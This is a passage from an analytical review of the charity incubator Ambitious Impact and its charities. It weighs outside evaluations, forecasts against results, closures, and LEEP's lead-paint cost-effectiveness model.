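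Raising money is some evidence of quality, because the donors include careful institutions. But one or two charities can account for much of the total. In 2023 AIM reported that GiveWell had given Fortify Health more than $10 million. If the $25 million that AIM reported for all 27 charities included that money, Fortify Health had received about 40% of the total.

GiveWell's grants come closer to the test that Savoie proposed. By AIM's 2025 report, GiveWell had funded nine of its charities, "almost 20%" of all those AIM had launched. This share understates AIM's success with GiveWell in some ways, because the other charities include animal groups that GiveWell does not fund and new ones that had barely started. But a grant is a weaker endorsement than a place among GiveWell's top charities. Adding the two charities that Animal Charity Evaluators has recommended brings the share to about 22%.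 If the 40% figure still holds, the rest has to come from Founders Pledge, other funders or AIM's own judgement. Outside evaluators have therefore backed a good part of the 2023 claim, though probably not all of it.

### Forecasts and later results

In 2025, Ambitious Impact (AIM) collected updates written by 15 of its charities. AIM described them as updates from some of its charities, and none reports a closure, so they are weak evidence about the average charity. They are more useful for checking earlier forecasts.

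Kaya Guides treats depression in India with self-help videos and phone calls. In 2023 AIM reported the team's estimates that it could be 45 times as good as cash at improving wellbeing, and that helping one more person might cost as little as $3.93 at scale. In 2024 the charity spent about $140 per person and produced 6 WELLBYs per $1,000, about two-thirds as much as cash. The charity equates its target of 45 WELLBYs per $1,000 with about five times cash, which puts cash at about 9 WELLBYs per $1,000. Its update describes the 2024 result as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash, which could be misread as an improvement on cash.

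The forecast was for a much larger programme, and the charity expects its cost to fall to $25 per person by the end of 2026. Even so, its new target is about a ninth of the old estimate. HealthLearn, which trains health workers online, had better results. Its own evaluation estimated that its newborn care course was 24 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, after some conservative discounts. Both charities would count as still operating in AIM's totals, so readers need results like these to tell them apart.

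### Outside reviews of AIM

No full, public, outside evaluation of AIM as an incubator appears to exist. The clearest source on this is Giving What We Can's *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubated Charities Fund*, which told donors that, as far as the organisation knew, no impact-focused evaluator had directly evaluated the programme. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, takes donations for AIM's seed grants but does not evaluate charities itself. It lists the fund because it thinks AIM works on important problems in a reasonably promising way, and it adds that evaluators have supported some of the charities.

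AIM's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has published very little of its reasoning. *Ambitious Impact — Farm Animal Welfare Charity Incubator* (2024) records a two-year grant of £985,000, about $1.3 million, to help create animal charities. It mentions an earlier grant but contains no estimate of how well AIM's previous animal charities had done. Open Philanthropy also lists four other grants to AIM, from $130,200 for founders' stipends to $1.6 million for general support. Its staff probably examined AIM closely before giving that much and then renewing some of it, so the grants are evidence of a favourable view, but outsiders cannot see the basis for that view.

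A reader commenting on the 2025 updates asked whether AIM had estimated the value of donating to its programme or its seed fund as a fraction of the value of donating to GiveWell's top charities. Nobody from AIM answered in the thread.

AIM's trustees plan to collect better data. They have considered a separate grantmaking team that would monitor and evaluate every charity AIM has launched, and AIM would share the results with other funders. If AIM also published the results, they could replace the 2023 percentages with data that readers can check, though AIM would still be assessing its own charities.

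### Charities that closed

AIM has given the closure rate only in round numbers. If a fifth of its charities close, about ten of the first fifty have closed or will. AIM's totals count launches, so they include charities that have since closed. *Our Track Record* still shows the founders of Healthier Hens in the 2021 cohort, though the charity closed in 2024. In 2023 a reader asked AIM for an account of its failed projects, and AIM replied that it already planned one. The most detailed accounts come from the founders.

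Healthier Hens tried to prevent broken breastbones in cage-free hens. In *Healthier Hens Y3 update* (2024), co-founders Lukas Jasiunas and Isaac Esparza reported that they had not found a cost-effective way to do this. They first tried changing the feed during the day so that hens got calcium at a better time. A controlled study at the University of Bern found that this led to poorer eggs and digestive problems, and either had no effect on fractures or made them slightly worse. In Kenya, where the charity worked, about 40% of the hens had fractures, but these were fairly mild.

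The team then looked at other problems on the farms. It estimated that relieving heat stress would do 256 times less good per dollar than putting more money into worldwide campaigns against cages, and that better access to water or feed would do 27 or 28 times less. Jasiunas and Esparza called the charity's direct contribution to hens "neutral to minimally positive". They had spent about $298,000 over three years, more than half of it on staff. Trouble raising money had slowed them and made it harder to keep staff involved, but they did not think it insurmountable. They also admitted underestimating how much depended on people, including farmers, vets, partners and their own team.

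In mid-2024, AIM recommended a hen charity that would tackle the same fractures by persuading the bodies that certify farms to set limits. The charity still had no founders when AIM advertised its February 2026 cohort. Healthier Hens' final report warned that there was still no clear way to reduce the fractures.

The Maternal Health Initiative closed because its founders stopped believing in the idea. It came out of the 2022 programme, so AIM's rule put it in the middle group in March 2023. It trained nurses and midwives in northern Ghana to advise new mothers about contraception, either one to one at check-ups in the first six weeks or more briefly at later immunisation visits. Between September and December 2023 it tested both versions in six hospitals.

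The share of women who received one-to-one advice rose from 18% to 40% at the early check-ups and from 28% to 56% at the immunisation visits. The founders wanted contraceptive use to rise by about ten percentage points. It went from 2% to 5% among women at the check-ups and from 15% to 14% among those at the immunisation visits, and neither change was statistically significant. When the charity phoned some of the women two weeks later, use in the check-up group had risen from nothing to 22%, but that figure came from 41 women and the founders did not trust it.

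The founders' further research found that almost all the women at the early check-ups were abstaining from sex, and nearly all were breastfeeding, which makes pregnancy less likely. National surveys from 39 countries suggested that new mothers are at little or no risk of pregnancy for more than 14 months on average, so contraception that a woman starts and stops within that time prevents very few pregnancies. The founders found only three studies of similar programmes that had measured pregnancies. Two showed no effect, and the third showed a 0.7% drop in pregnancies that came too soon after a birth.

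The founders concluded that even a ten-point rise in contraceptive use would not have made the programme worth expanding. They considered a different programme in Ghana and other family planning work, but neither seemed good enough. In Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning*, one of them stressed that the charity had not run out of money. The charity gave its remaining funding to other organisations.

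AIM's research could have caught some of this. According to Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down*, AIM recommended the idea in 2020. It could not have used the three pregnancy studies, which came out in 2021, 2022 and 2024, though two were out by the end of the year the charity launched. But the survey data on abstinence and breastfeeding were probably available much earlier, and AIM could have asked how many of the women were at risk of pregnancy at all.

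An outside evaluator might well have missed it too. Major health organisations recommended the practice as "proven" because it increased contraceptive use, and few researchers had measured its later effects. This is the third kind of failure that the commenter described to Savoie, in which AIM and its evaluators rely on the same incomplete evidence. The founders found the problem only after they had worked in the field and returned to the research. The 40/40/20 system would count their charity as a failure, although they tested AIM's idea honestly and stopped when it fell short.

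In both closing statements, the founders put most of the blame on the intervention, and less on money or management. But founders may judge themselves less harshly than an outsider would, and those whose charities closed because of a quarrel are probably less likely to publish a careful report. Two cases out of perhaps ten are too few to show why AIM's charities usually close.

A failed charity may cost donors relatively little. If ten charities each spent as much as Healthier Hens before closing, they would spend about $3 million in total, less than 5% of the $68 million that AIM's charities have raised. A charity that carries on for years without clear results could cost donors more than one that closes.

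Animal Ask, a research group launched in 2020 to help animal charities choose their campaigns, shows how hard it can be to recognise such a case. Animal Ask (2025) reviewed its 57 major projects and judged that two had had a positive impact, 17 had had none and 14 were still under way. It regarded the evidence of its impact as tentative, and asked donors for $185,000 to continue in 2026. The two successes might justify the whole cost if they changed large campaigns, but that depends on what the campaigners would have done without the advice.

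In 2026, Ambitious Impact argued that charities take different routes to impact and that holding them all to the same standards can be counterproductive. This is fair for a research group like Animal Ask, whose impact can't be measured by counting patients. But a charity with its own standard needs to set it in advance, including the result that would persuade it to close. The Maternal Health Initiative could decide to close partly because it had worked out before its pilot how large an effect it needed.

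## Health charities assessed by GiveWell and Founders Pledge

Savoie responded to the concern that AIM was evaluating its own work by leaving the assessment to outside evaluators. GiveWell and Founders Pledge have most closely examined charities that deliver a health service, because analysts can count the people served and can often use trials of similar programmes.

### Fortify Health

Fortify Health helps Indian mills add iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 to wheat flour, mainly to reduce anaemia. It pays for and installs automatic dosing machines, supplies the nutrient mix and trains the millers, who sell the flour to ordinary customers. GiveWell has made or recommended four grants to the charity.

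| Date | Grant | Estimated cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | $295,217 | 15x cash at scale |
| August 2019 | $1,005,716 over two years | |
| December 2021 | $8.2 million over five years | about 5x cash in the first three years, 8x if the charity met its targets |
| 2026 | $10 million over two years | about 12x cash for July 2022 to June 2025 |

GiveWell expected its first estimate to shrink, as its estimates usually do when researchers refine them. It also saw about a 50% chance that the charity would sign up no mills in its first year (*Fortify Health*, 2018). The charity did sign up mills, and GiveWell (2020) published its reasons for a second grant, but growth was slower than planned. By November 2021, 15 mills had signed contracts, but only three had launched fortified flour.

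GiveWell's third grant to Fortify Health had an estimated cost-effectiveness of 5x, below the 8x that GiveWell usually required. According to *Fortify Health*, GiveWell's page on the grant, it made the grant partly to find out whether the charity could grow. GiveWell put the chance of making a further grant at 60%, and thought this possibility made the third grant worth funding.

In 2026 GiveWell published a "lookback" comparing the expected and actual results of its grant to Fortify Health. The charity had grown from seven mills to 125 on the open market, against a target of 83, and had reached each person at about half the expected cost. GiveWell concluded in *Podcast Episode 30* that the grant had been about twice as cost-effective as forecast, and its *May 2026 updates* announced $10 million in renewed support. *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash* (Senanayake, 2026), an account from inside the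 charity, reports that cost-effectiveness rose from 5 to 12 times that of cash, and gives a provisional figure of 16.5 times for the charity's current work.

Part of that rise comes from changes in GiveWell's calculation. GiveWell now counts two benefits it left out in 2021, fewer newborn deaths and a greater capacity for physical work. It also lowered its estimate of how much wheat flour a customer eats, from 191 grams a day to 132, after the research firm IDinsight collected data on the people the charity reaches. That is still above the 75 grams that the World Health Organization considers enough to reduce anaemia in a population. At the lower estimate, a tonne of flour reaches about 45% more people, but each of them gets less iron.

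This affects how to read the headline result that the charity reached 28% more people than projected with 69% of the budget. If the projection used the old consumption figure and the result used the new one, the charity produced about 12% less flour than planned, which would fit Senanayake's admission that it missed its production targets in two years. Its cost per tonne would then have been about a fifth below plan, a good result but much less striking than halving the cost per person. Senanayake attributes the gain from 5x to 12x mostly to operations. He may be right, since GiveWell's 5x included a discount for a 40% chance of slow growth, but the changes to the model may explain more of the gain than he suggests.

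According to Giving What We Can's *Fortify Health*, the charity had aimed to reach at least 4.5 million people by 2025. By June 2025 it was reaching about 12 million a month, or roughly 8 million on the old consumption figure.

It is harder to establish how much the iron helps people. Giving What We Can cites a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which fortified wheat flour cut anaemia by 27%. But doctors define anaemia by how a person's haemoglobin compares with typical levels, not by symptoms, so a fall in anaemia does not show how much better anyone feels. GiveWell is funding a randomised trial in Bangladesh to find the haemoglobin levels at which people notice a difference. In GiveWell's 2021 model, 44% of the benefit came from better cognition in adults, and GiveWell listed the evidence on cognition among its uncertainties.

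Akash argued in *Cost effectiveness of iron fortification in India is lower* that GiveWell had overrated the programme. GiveWell replied that he was right to stress external validity, meaning whether results from studies elsewhere hold for the people who eat this flour. It expected to research this further before making more grants.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that AIM incubated in 2019, reached a lower value for Fortify Health by measuring wellbeing instead of health and income, estimating 22 WELLBYs per $1,000. Most people who benefit gain very little, about 0.01 WELLBYs for an anaemic person who eats the fortified flour for a year. A child whose mother eats it during pregnancy gains 0.4, but that estimate depends on a single trial. If cash produces about 9 WELLBYs per $1,000, a rate derived from Kaya Guides' figures, Fortify Health is about two and a half times as good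 as cash. That is half of GiveWell's 2021 forecast and a fifth of its later estimate. The gap probably comes more from what the two organisations count as a benefit than from disagreement about the flour's effects.

GiveWell's favourable result covers only the open market. The 2021 grant also set aside $1.9 million to get fortified flour into government food schemes, starting with residential schools in Maharashtra. GiveWell did not model the benefits of this part, and it accepted the charity's claim that the work needed five years of funding without checking it. The charity approached senior officials for three years and secured one year-long pilot. Officials would not approve a pilot without local evidence, which the charity needed a pilot to produce. Talks in Maharashtra began in 2019, and the responsible official finally refused in July 2024. The charity now starts with smaller local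 bodies and has begun work with a school meals programme in Gujarat that serves about 555,000 students a day.

### Whether Fortify Health belongs in the count

AIM's website lists Fortify Health among Charity Entrepreneurship's charities. But when Joey Savoie wrote about what had made AIM credible at the start, he included Fortify Health among the projects that GiveWell had supported "prior to CE's founding". His account is consistent with the charity's start in September 2017, well before AIM's first programme.

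AIM's founders contributed to Fortify Health, which chose to fortify flour partly because of research by Charity Science and received seed money and mentoring from Savoie's team. The charity is therefore fair evidence that this style of research can find a good idea, but not that AIM can select, train and pair founders, because nobody did that for Fortify Health.

It also fits badly with Savoie's warning to other incubators against offering a "CE light", since the charity with the best-documented success had only an hour of mentoring a week. One case cannot refute him, particularly as founders who do well with little help may be unusual, but this one makes an awkward lead example.

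Leaving Fortify Health out would also lower AIM's fundraising total, by about 14% if the $68 million includes GiveWell's first three grants.

### Suvita

Suvita came more clearly out of the programme, although it merged with the older Charity Science Health. Like that charity, it sends vaccination reminders by text message. It also recruits "immunisation ambassadors", well-connected local people who agree to pass on information about vaccination.

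In 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship reported that outside organisations, such as Founders Pledge, rated Suvita's programme at scale as similar to GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell interviewed the co-founders in November 2021 (*A conversation with Suvita, November 22, 2021*) and made a three-year grant of $3,305,079 in April 2023, nearly four years after the charity's training. It estimated that the grant would be 23 times as good as cash transfers, well above the 10 times it then required.

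About $2 million of the grant was for text messages in the state of Maharashtra, and GiveWell published the steps behind its estimate for that part:

- At $0.39 per child, the money enrols about five million children.
- The messages raise vaccination rates by about two percentage points, so about 100,000 more children get their vaccines.
- An unvaccinated child in Maharashtra has a 0.4% risk of dying before the age of five from a disease that the vaccines target, and vaccination removes about 90% of that risk.
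- This prevents about 460 deaths, at $4,356 each. (The rounded numbers above would give somewhat fewer.)

Preventing those deaths is enough to make the messages 8 times as good as cash. GiveWell reached 26x for Maharashtra by adding deaths prevented at later ages, higher adult incomes, and adjustments for benefits such as more breastfeeding. If the true rise is one point instead of two, the total falls to 13x, and if it is four points, the total doubles to 52x.

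GiveWell had no measurement of that rise from Suvita's own work, so it used a figure close to the one in its model of a similar programme in Pakistan. For the ambassadors, it used a seven-point rise that Suvita had calculated from a large randomised trial in Haryana, another Indian state. GiveWell said it had not yet reviewed that trial in depth, and listed this missing research as its main reservation.

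GiveWell's *Short Message Service (SMS) Reminders to Increase Infant Vaccination* (2024) pooled 16 trials from poorer countries and found that text message reminders cut the number of unvaccinated children by 34%. GiveWell reduced this estimate to 15% to allow for weaknesses in the trials and for programmes working less well outside them. The trials' results differed widely, so GiveWell was very unsure what any particular charity would achieve.

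GiveWell left the Haryana trial out of its pooled estimate because the researchers had tested reminders together with incentives and ambassadors. Adding the trial's results for reminders alone barely changed the estimate. The Mulago Foundation, which has put $1 million into Suvita since 2021, was more concerned about the trial. In April 2026, it noted that the Haryana researchers had found no effect from text messages, though it accepted that studies elsewhere suggest a modest one.

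Mulago was more interested in the ambassadors. In Haryana, full vaccination rose from about 40% to 62% where researchers used trusted local people as ambassadors, a gain three times as large as the one in GiveWell's model. But Suvita finds and uses its ambassadors differently, and it had no results of its own showing that they work. Mulago wrote, "We don't know if the model has impact yet." Mulago still funds Suvita because the idea is cheap and could spread quickly.

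Founders Pledge was more optimistic than either. It estimated that a donation of $100,000 would prevent about 52 children's deaths, at a cost of about $1,900 per death, less than half of GiveWell's figure for Maharashtra. The two estimates cover somewhat different work, because Founders Pledge included the ambassadors and the state of Bihar, where GiveWell put an unvaccinated child's risk of death at three times the risk in Maharashtra. Founders Pledge warned readers not to take its number literally. It relied on the same Haryana trial for the ambassadors, so its support adds little independent evidence on that half of the programme.

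Suvita's costs have been roughly what GiveWell assumed. Mulago reported in 2026 that text messages cost $0.25 per child in Maharashtra and $1.01 in Bihar, both less than GiveWell's figures, while ambassadors cost $2.17, slightly more. As GiveWell forecast, Suvita extended its messages to every district of Maharashtra by January 2024.

The number of ambassadors has grown more slowly. GiveWell's grant was meant to increase it from 5,000 to 35,000, but Giving What We Can reports just more than 9,800. Mulago says that Suvita is testing its approach in one district in each state and will not expand until it is confident in the method. GiveWell's 23x estimate assumed that both halves of the programme would grow.

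Rising vaccination rates in India also reduce the number of missed vaccinations that reminders can prevent. When GiveWell made its grant, Suvita estimated that 25% to 30% of infants in its two states had missed some of their vaccines. A 15% cut in that number would be about four percentage points, twice what GiveWell had assumed. In July 2026, The Wire reported that India's latest national survey put full immunisation at 82.6% to 87.1%, depending on the measure. If Suvita's states are similar, the same 15% cut would now be only about two to two and a half points. The families whose infants still miss vaccines, such as migrant workers, are also harder to reach by phone.

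The method may do more good in Nigeria, where Notify Health copies it. GiveWell estimates that a typical reminder programme there is 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, even at $2.90 per child, because more children miss vaccines and those who miss them are much more likely to die. But Notify Health's founders had little experience of Nigeria, and GiveWell acknowledged that it had limited experience judging such young organisations.

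### Family Empowerment Media

Family Empowerment Media, launched in 2021, aims to prevent deaths and illness from unintended pregnancies by broadcasting information about contraception on the radio in Nigeria. Its founders estimated that it could be 22 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and AIM reported a similar Founders Pledge estimate of 26 times.

These two figures may be close only because differences in the analysts' methods happen to cancel out. Coefficient Giving compared its method with GiveWell's and found that in 2022 its own rated the same grants 18% higher. GiveWell discounted the evidence more heavily, which lowered its estimates, but counted more side benefits, such as higher incomes, which raised them.

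The most concrete result comes from Kano state, where the charity reached 5.6 million people. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that contraceptive use rose by 75% in a period that overlapped with the campaign. It said this amounted to 250,000 new users, which implies about 330,000 beforehand, and about 200 fewer maternal deaths. Because this only compares use before and after, other changes in Kano at the time, such as better supplies at clinics, could explain some or all of the rise. If the broadcasts caused all of it, they persuaded roughly one listener in 22.

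The Maternal Health Initiative found that even a real rise in contraceptive use may prevent few pregnancies if the women were unlikely to conceive anyway. Many women in a radio audience are at higher risk of pregnancy than new mothers, so this problem is probably smaller for radio campaigns, but an estimate of their benefit still needs to allow for it.

AIM has backed several related ideas in Nigeria since then. Lafiya Nigeria distributes an injectable contraceptive that women can use at home, and Rethink Priorities' modelling suggests it may have saved 602 lives in 2024. The Access to Medicines Initiative helps clinics keep contraceptives in stock. It says up to 85% of public clinics have run out of at least one method. The three charities could help each other, since a broadcast does little good if the clinic has no contraceptives. But where they work in the same state, each could also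 claim credit for helping the same woman.

AIM was impressed enough by the radio charity's early growth to focus its next round of research on mass media. One later charity, NOVAH, makes radio dramas in Rwanda to reduce violence between partners. AIM reported that 90% of listeners in NOVAH's first evaluation said their relationship had improved significantly. The evaluation was qualitative, and NOVAH plans a more rigorous one.

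### Kaya Guides: forecast against result

Fortify Health beat GiveWell's forecast. Kaya Guides, a charity that treats depression in India, has so far done much worse than forecast. Its benefit in 2024 was about two-thirds that of cash transfers, compared with a forecast of 45 times that of cash transfers.

The charity delivers an adapted World Health Organization programme in Hindi over WhatsApp. For eight weeks, participants watch videos that teach self-help techniques and have a weekly 15-minute call with a trained lay counsellor. In 2024, 40% of them at least halved their score on a standard depression questionnaire, and 25% reached remission. Some depressed people improve without treatment, so the evidence that the programme causes the improvement comes mainly from three randomised trials of the original version. The charity says its participants improve by about as much as those in the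 trials.

In 2024 the charity produced 6 WELLBYs per $1,000 at a cost of $140 per person, or roughly 0.84 WELLBYs each. If the benefit per person stays the same and the cost falls to $25 as planned, $1,000 will treat 40 people and produce about 34 WELLBYs. Reaching the target of 45 would require each participant to gain about a third more than in 2024. The charity says it plans to maintain its effect on depression, not increase it.

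The same calculation helps to explain why the first forecast was far too high. Even at the team's target cost of $3.93 per extra person, a benefit of 0.84 WELLBYs each would make the programme about 24 times as good as cash, roughly half the forecast. High early costs therefore explain most of the gap, but the forecast must also have assumed a larger benefit per person or a lower value for cash. Kaya Guides now hopes to cut the cost per extra person to about $6 by 2030, which would make the programme about 16 times as good as cash.

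All of this depends on the charity growing. When it reported these figures in 2025, it was treating about 80 people a month, and its target is 15,000 a year, more than fifteen times that rate. Weekly phone calls are harder to scale up than text messages or flour machines, because each new group of participants needs more counsellors.

Vida Plena, which offers group therapy for depression in Ecuador and came from the same 2022 cohort, has also lowered its estimate of its cost-effectiveness. In 2023 it estimated that, at scale, it could be at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By 2025 its estimate was $72 per WELLBY, or about 14 WELLBYs per $1,000, which is about one and a half times the figure for cash that Kaya Guides uses. Its expected cost of $130 per person already assumes that it operates at scale, so it has less room than Kaya Guides to become more cost-effective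 by growing.

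## The Lead Exposure Elimination Project

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), from AIM's 2020 programme, tries to get lead out of paint by persuading governments to limit it and helping manufacturers to stop using it. It is AIM's best-known policy success, but its effect is harder to measure than that of charities that send vaccination reminders or treat depression, which can at least count the people they serve. To estimate how much good LEEP does, an analyst has to guess when each country would have dealt with lead paint without it.

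### Why lead paint

Lead permanently damages children's brains, which lowers their intelligence and later their earnings. In adults it contributes to high blood pressure and heart disease. The World Health Organization's draft *Technical package on lead poisoning prevention* (2026) estimates that lead causes 3.5 million deaths and the loss of more than 71 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year. About one child in three worldwide has lead poisoning, usually defined as more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

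Paint manufacturers use lead compounds as yellow and red pigments and to help oil-based paint dry. As the paint wears, especially on doors and windows, it sheds dust and flakes that children can swallow. Lead-free ingredients exist. United Nations agencies recommend a limit of 90 parts per million of lead in paint, but LEEP estimates that about half of the world's countries do not regulate it.

The idea for the charity came from AIM's research. In *Lead paint regulation*, Ladak (2020) judged that campaigning for legal limits would be highly cost-effective. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN) was already doing this, but Ladak argued that there was plenty of room for a new charity, which could work with IPEN and draw on its expertise. AIM announced the idea in mid-August 2020. Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty launched LEEP that October with a $60,000 grant, according to the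 EA Forum.

### The method

LEEP does roughly the same things in each country:

1. Staff buy white, yellow and red oil-based paint from every main brand on sale and send samples to a certified laboratory.
2. They show the results to government officials and paint manufacturers.
3. They help officials to draft a legal limit, or to enforce one that already exists.
4. A paint technologist gives manufacturers free advice on changing their formulas, and LEEP helps them find suppliers and gives them samples of lead-free ingredients.
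5. Staff buy paint from the shops and test it again.

LEEP's work with officials and its work with manufacturers depend on each other. Lead-free yellow and red pigments generally cost more, so a company that switches first may lose customers to its competitors. An enforced government limit on lead removes that worry. LEEP found that manufacturers in Malawi became keener to talk once they had a date for phasing out lead.

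The first round of tests can also show that a country does not need the programme. In Botswana, LEEP found less than 100 ppm of lead in every sample, mostly because shops in the capital sold paint from South Africa, which already limited lead in paint. LEEP gave further work in Botswana a low priority.

### Malawi

LEEP started in Malawi. In November and December 2020, LEEP and researchers from the University of Malawi visited more than 20 shops in three cities and bought 23 cans of paint from eight brands (LEEP, *Study Results*). One red paint contained 17,000 ppm of lead, almost 190 times the recommended limit.

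Malawi's national standards already banned lead in household paint, as Malawi24 reported. The Malawi Bureau of Standards had not enforced the ban because, it told LEEP, nobody knew that the paint contained lead. According to LEEP (2021), the Bureau called the results a "wake-up call" and promised in January 2021, LEEP's fourth month, to start enforcing the ban immediately. In April it confirmed that it would collect samples to check for compliance. AIM dates LEEP's first policy change, the enforcement of this ban, to eight months after LEEP started. Getting an existing rule enforced is probably easier than winning a new law, and it protects children just as well if the checks are effective.

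In September 2023 LEEP and the Bureau bought another 20 cans. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* reported that the market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from about 67% to 24%. Nearly all of the fall came from one brand, Rainbow, which had about 45% of the market and had stopped using lead after LEEP contacted its manufacturer. Medal, a smaller brand from the same company, still contained lead, although the company told LEEP that it had stopped using lead in Medal too after the test.

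The results for individual paints were more mixed. Of the 15 paints that LEEP tested in both years, nine contained lead the first time and five the second time. Four of those five had more lead than before, including a yellow paint whose lead level rose from 760 ppm to 9,600 ppm. The level in the fifth, a green paint, fell from 3,900 ppm to 360 ppm. Monolux still sold some lead paint but seemed to have removed the lead from its white paint.

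LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reported that brands using lead-based ingredients had only 4% of the Malawian market, down from 89% in the first study, but that brands over the limit had 48%, up from 35% in 2024. LEEP attributed this to contamination at two large manufacturers, whose paint was 10 to 100 ppm over the limit, compared with thousands of ppm over it in 2021. The fall from thousands of ppm to below 200 probably matters much more for children's health than the breach does. However, brands with almost half the market are breaking a rule that the Bureau promised five years ago to enforce.

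These percentages are approximate because LEEP estimates market shares from conversations with manufacturers and shopkeepers. It also seems to have revised its estimates, since 89% of the market cannot have used lead ingredients in 2021 if only 67% sold lead paint.

### Progress in other countries

By the end of 2025 LEEP had programmes in 40 countries, which account for 76% of births in low- and middle-income countries. Far fewer countries had reached the later steps, according to the totals in LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026). The first total below is higher than 40 partly because it includes Botswana.

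| Milestone | Countries |
|---|---|
| Programme started | 42 |
| Paint studies completed | 33 |
| Manufacturers with over half of the lead paint market taking steps to switch | 20 |
| New regulation in place | 7 |
| Government reports enforcement | 3 |
| Repeat test shows lead paint's market share down by more than 50% | 3 |
| Repeat test shows it down by more than 80% | 0 |

Another 12 countries already had regulations when LEEP arrived. Of the seven countries with new regulations, Burundi, Liberia, Niger, Peru and Sierra Leone introduced theirs in 2025. LEEP's website now lists eight countries with new regulations and work in more than 50. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has moved unusually fast. LEEP began testing paint there in July 2025, and the government had drafted standards by December. It has since adopted them, but officials still had to publish them in the official gazette,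 according to LEEP's *New Research Drives Regulatory Action in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. Governments in richer countries, such as Indonesia and Türkiye, have been slower and less predictable.

LEEP's largest measured result is in Pakistan. Its *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025) reports that the market share of brands selling lead paint fell from 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, after 20 brands, including eight of the largest, removed lead from their products. LEEP estimates that this will protect more than 7.5 million children. Pakistan already had a limit on lead in paint when LEEP began work there, so the limit alone had not been enough. Pakistan was also the only country in LEEP's programme to have issued penalties by the end of 2025.

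The figure of 20 countries where manufacturers are taking steps to switch is weaker evidence, because it relies on manufacturers' own reports and counts ordering new pigments as a step. LEEP had hoped that manufacturers with 80% of the lead paint market, or all of it in countries with few manufacturers, would take such steps, but only Colombia has reached that goal. In most countries, many small companies make the rest of the paint, and LEEP finds them hard to reach one by one.

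LEEP received $13.3 million in 2025, more than 200 times its first grant. Its donors included Bloomberg Philanthropies and Coefficient Giving. It spent $4.9 million, three times as much as in 2024, and grew from 18 staff to 43.

### How LEEP gets to $14

LEEP estimated that its Malawi programme would avert a DALY, or the equivalent in income, for $14. It updated the model behind this estimate in January 2022. The main steps are:

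- **Children poisoned by paint.** About 3.4 million children in Malawi have lead poisoning. Dividing by 18 years of childhood gives about 190,000 new cases a year. LEEP assumes that paint causes 20% of them, or about 38,000.
- **Two futures.** With LEEP, enforcement starts after one year. Without it, enforcement starts after nine. Once it starts, half of the paint market complies by the second year and all of it by the fifteenth. Lead paint leaves homes slowly, because LEEP assumes that people repaint or replace only 2% of homes a year.
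- **Benefit.** Over 20 years the difference between the two futures is about 215,000 children who avoid lead poisoning. They gain about 8,000 DALYs in health and $180 million in earnings. LEEP counts 2.8 years of income as one DALY, so the earnings are worth about 35,000 more. The total is 43,000 "DALY-equivalents".
- **Cost.** LEEP spends $80,000 a year for five years, and the government spends $75,000 a year for eight. LEEP counts only half of the government's spending, because it expects that the money would otherwise have gone to less useful work. After discounting for time, the total is about $590,000.

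Dividing $590,000 by 43,000 gives about $14 per DALY-equivalent. LEEP compared this with about $836 for GiveDirectly's cash transfers, but warned that researchers have studied GiveDirectly far more thoroughly.

The result depends heavily on how many years LEEP brought enforcement forward, and LEEP calls its figure of eight years "a guess". In a simplified version of the model that splits the $590,000 in proportion to the two budgets, LEEP's own work costs about $337,000 however early enforcement starts, and the government's costs rise by about $32,000 for each year gained. Each year gained adds about 5,375 DALY-equivalents (43,000 divided by eight).

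| Years brought forward | Cost | DALY-equivalents | Cost per DALY-equivalent | LEEP's full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $716,000 | 64,500 | $11 | $12 |
| 8 | $590,000 | 43,000 | $14 | $14 |
| 5 | $495,000 | 26,875 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 | $464,000 | 21,500 | $22 | $21 |
| 2 | $400,000 | 10,750 | $37 | |
| 1 | $369,000 | 5,375 | $69 | |

The simplified version stays close to LEEP's own results, so it is probably a fair guide to the shorter periods that LEEP did not report. The cost rises steeply when the gain is short, because LEEP does the same work to gain one year as to gain eight. But even if LEEP gained only one year, the programme would be about 12 times as cost-effective as cash.

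### Other assumptions in the model

Nobody has measured how much of Malawi's lead poisoning comes from paint. LEEP assumed 20%, reduced from an estimate of 70% for the United States. If the share were 5%, the cost would be $48 per DALY-equivalent. In a presentation on lead in Malawi, Zimba pointed to contaminated soil, water and dust near battery recycling sites, mines and waste dumps, which a paint standard will not affect. LEEP has also begun work on spices, eyeliner and plastic food containers.

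If both assumptions are too generous, the programme is much less cost-effective. With two years gained and paint causing 5% of cases, it would cost roughly $127 per DALY-equivalent. That would make it six to seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers, below the 8 to 10 times that GiveWell has usually required.

Higher earnings account for about 80% of the benefit. LEEP based its estimate of them mainly on a 2013 study, but assumed that each lost IQ point lowers earnings by 1% rather than the study's 2%. The study put the annual loss from lead in poorer countries at $977 billion. LEEP's *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?* repeated the calculation with newer data and estimated $906 billion. But *Lead-attributable productivity losses in low- and middle-income countries* (2025) put the loss at $305 billion to $499 billion, about a third to a half of the 2013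 figure. Some of the gap may come from different ways of converting currencies. If LEEP halved the effect on earnings again, its estimated cost per unit of benefit would rise from $14 to $23.

A reader of LEEP's launch post asked whether lead causes these losses, since poor living conditions could explain both lead exposure and low earnings. LEEP replied that most of the evidence comes from studies that follow children over time, and pointed to one well-designed study of an intervention.

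The repeat tests in Malawi also help to check LEEP's assumption about how quickly manufacturers comply. Its model projected a 53% fall in non-compliance by 2023, and the test that year found 64%. On the same schedule, roughly 60% of the market should have complied by 2025. The latest test found that 52% did, although the share of the market still using lead ingredients was far lower than forecast. These tests measure paint in shops, so LEEP still relies on the model to predict how much less lead will reach children's blood.

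### The price per child

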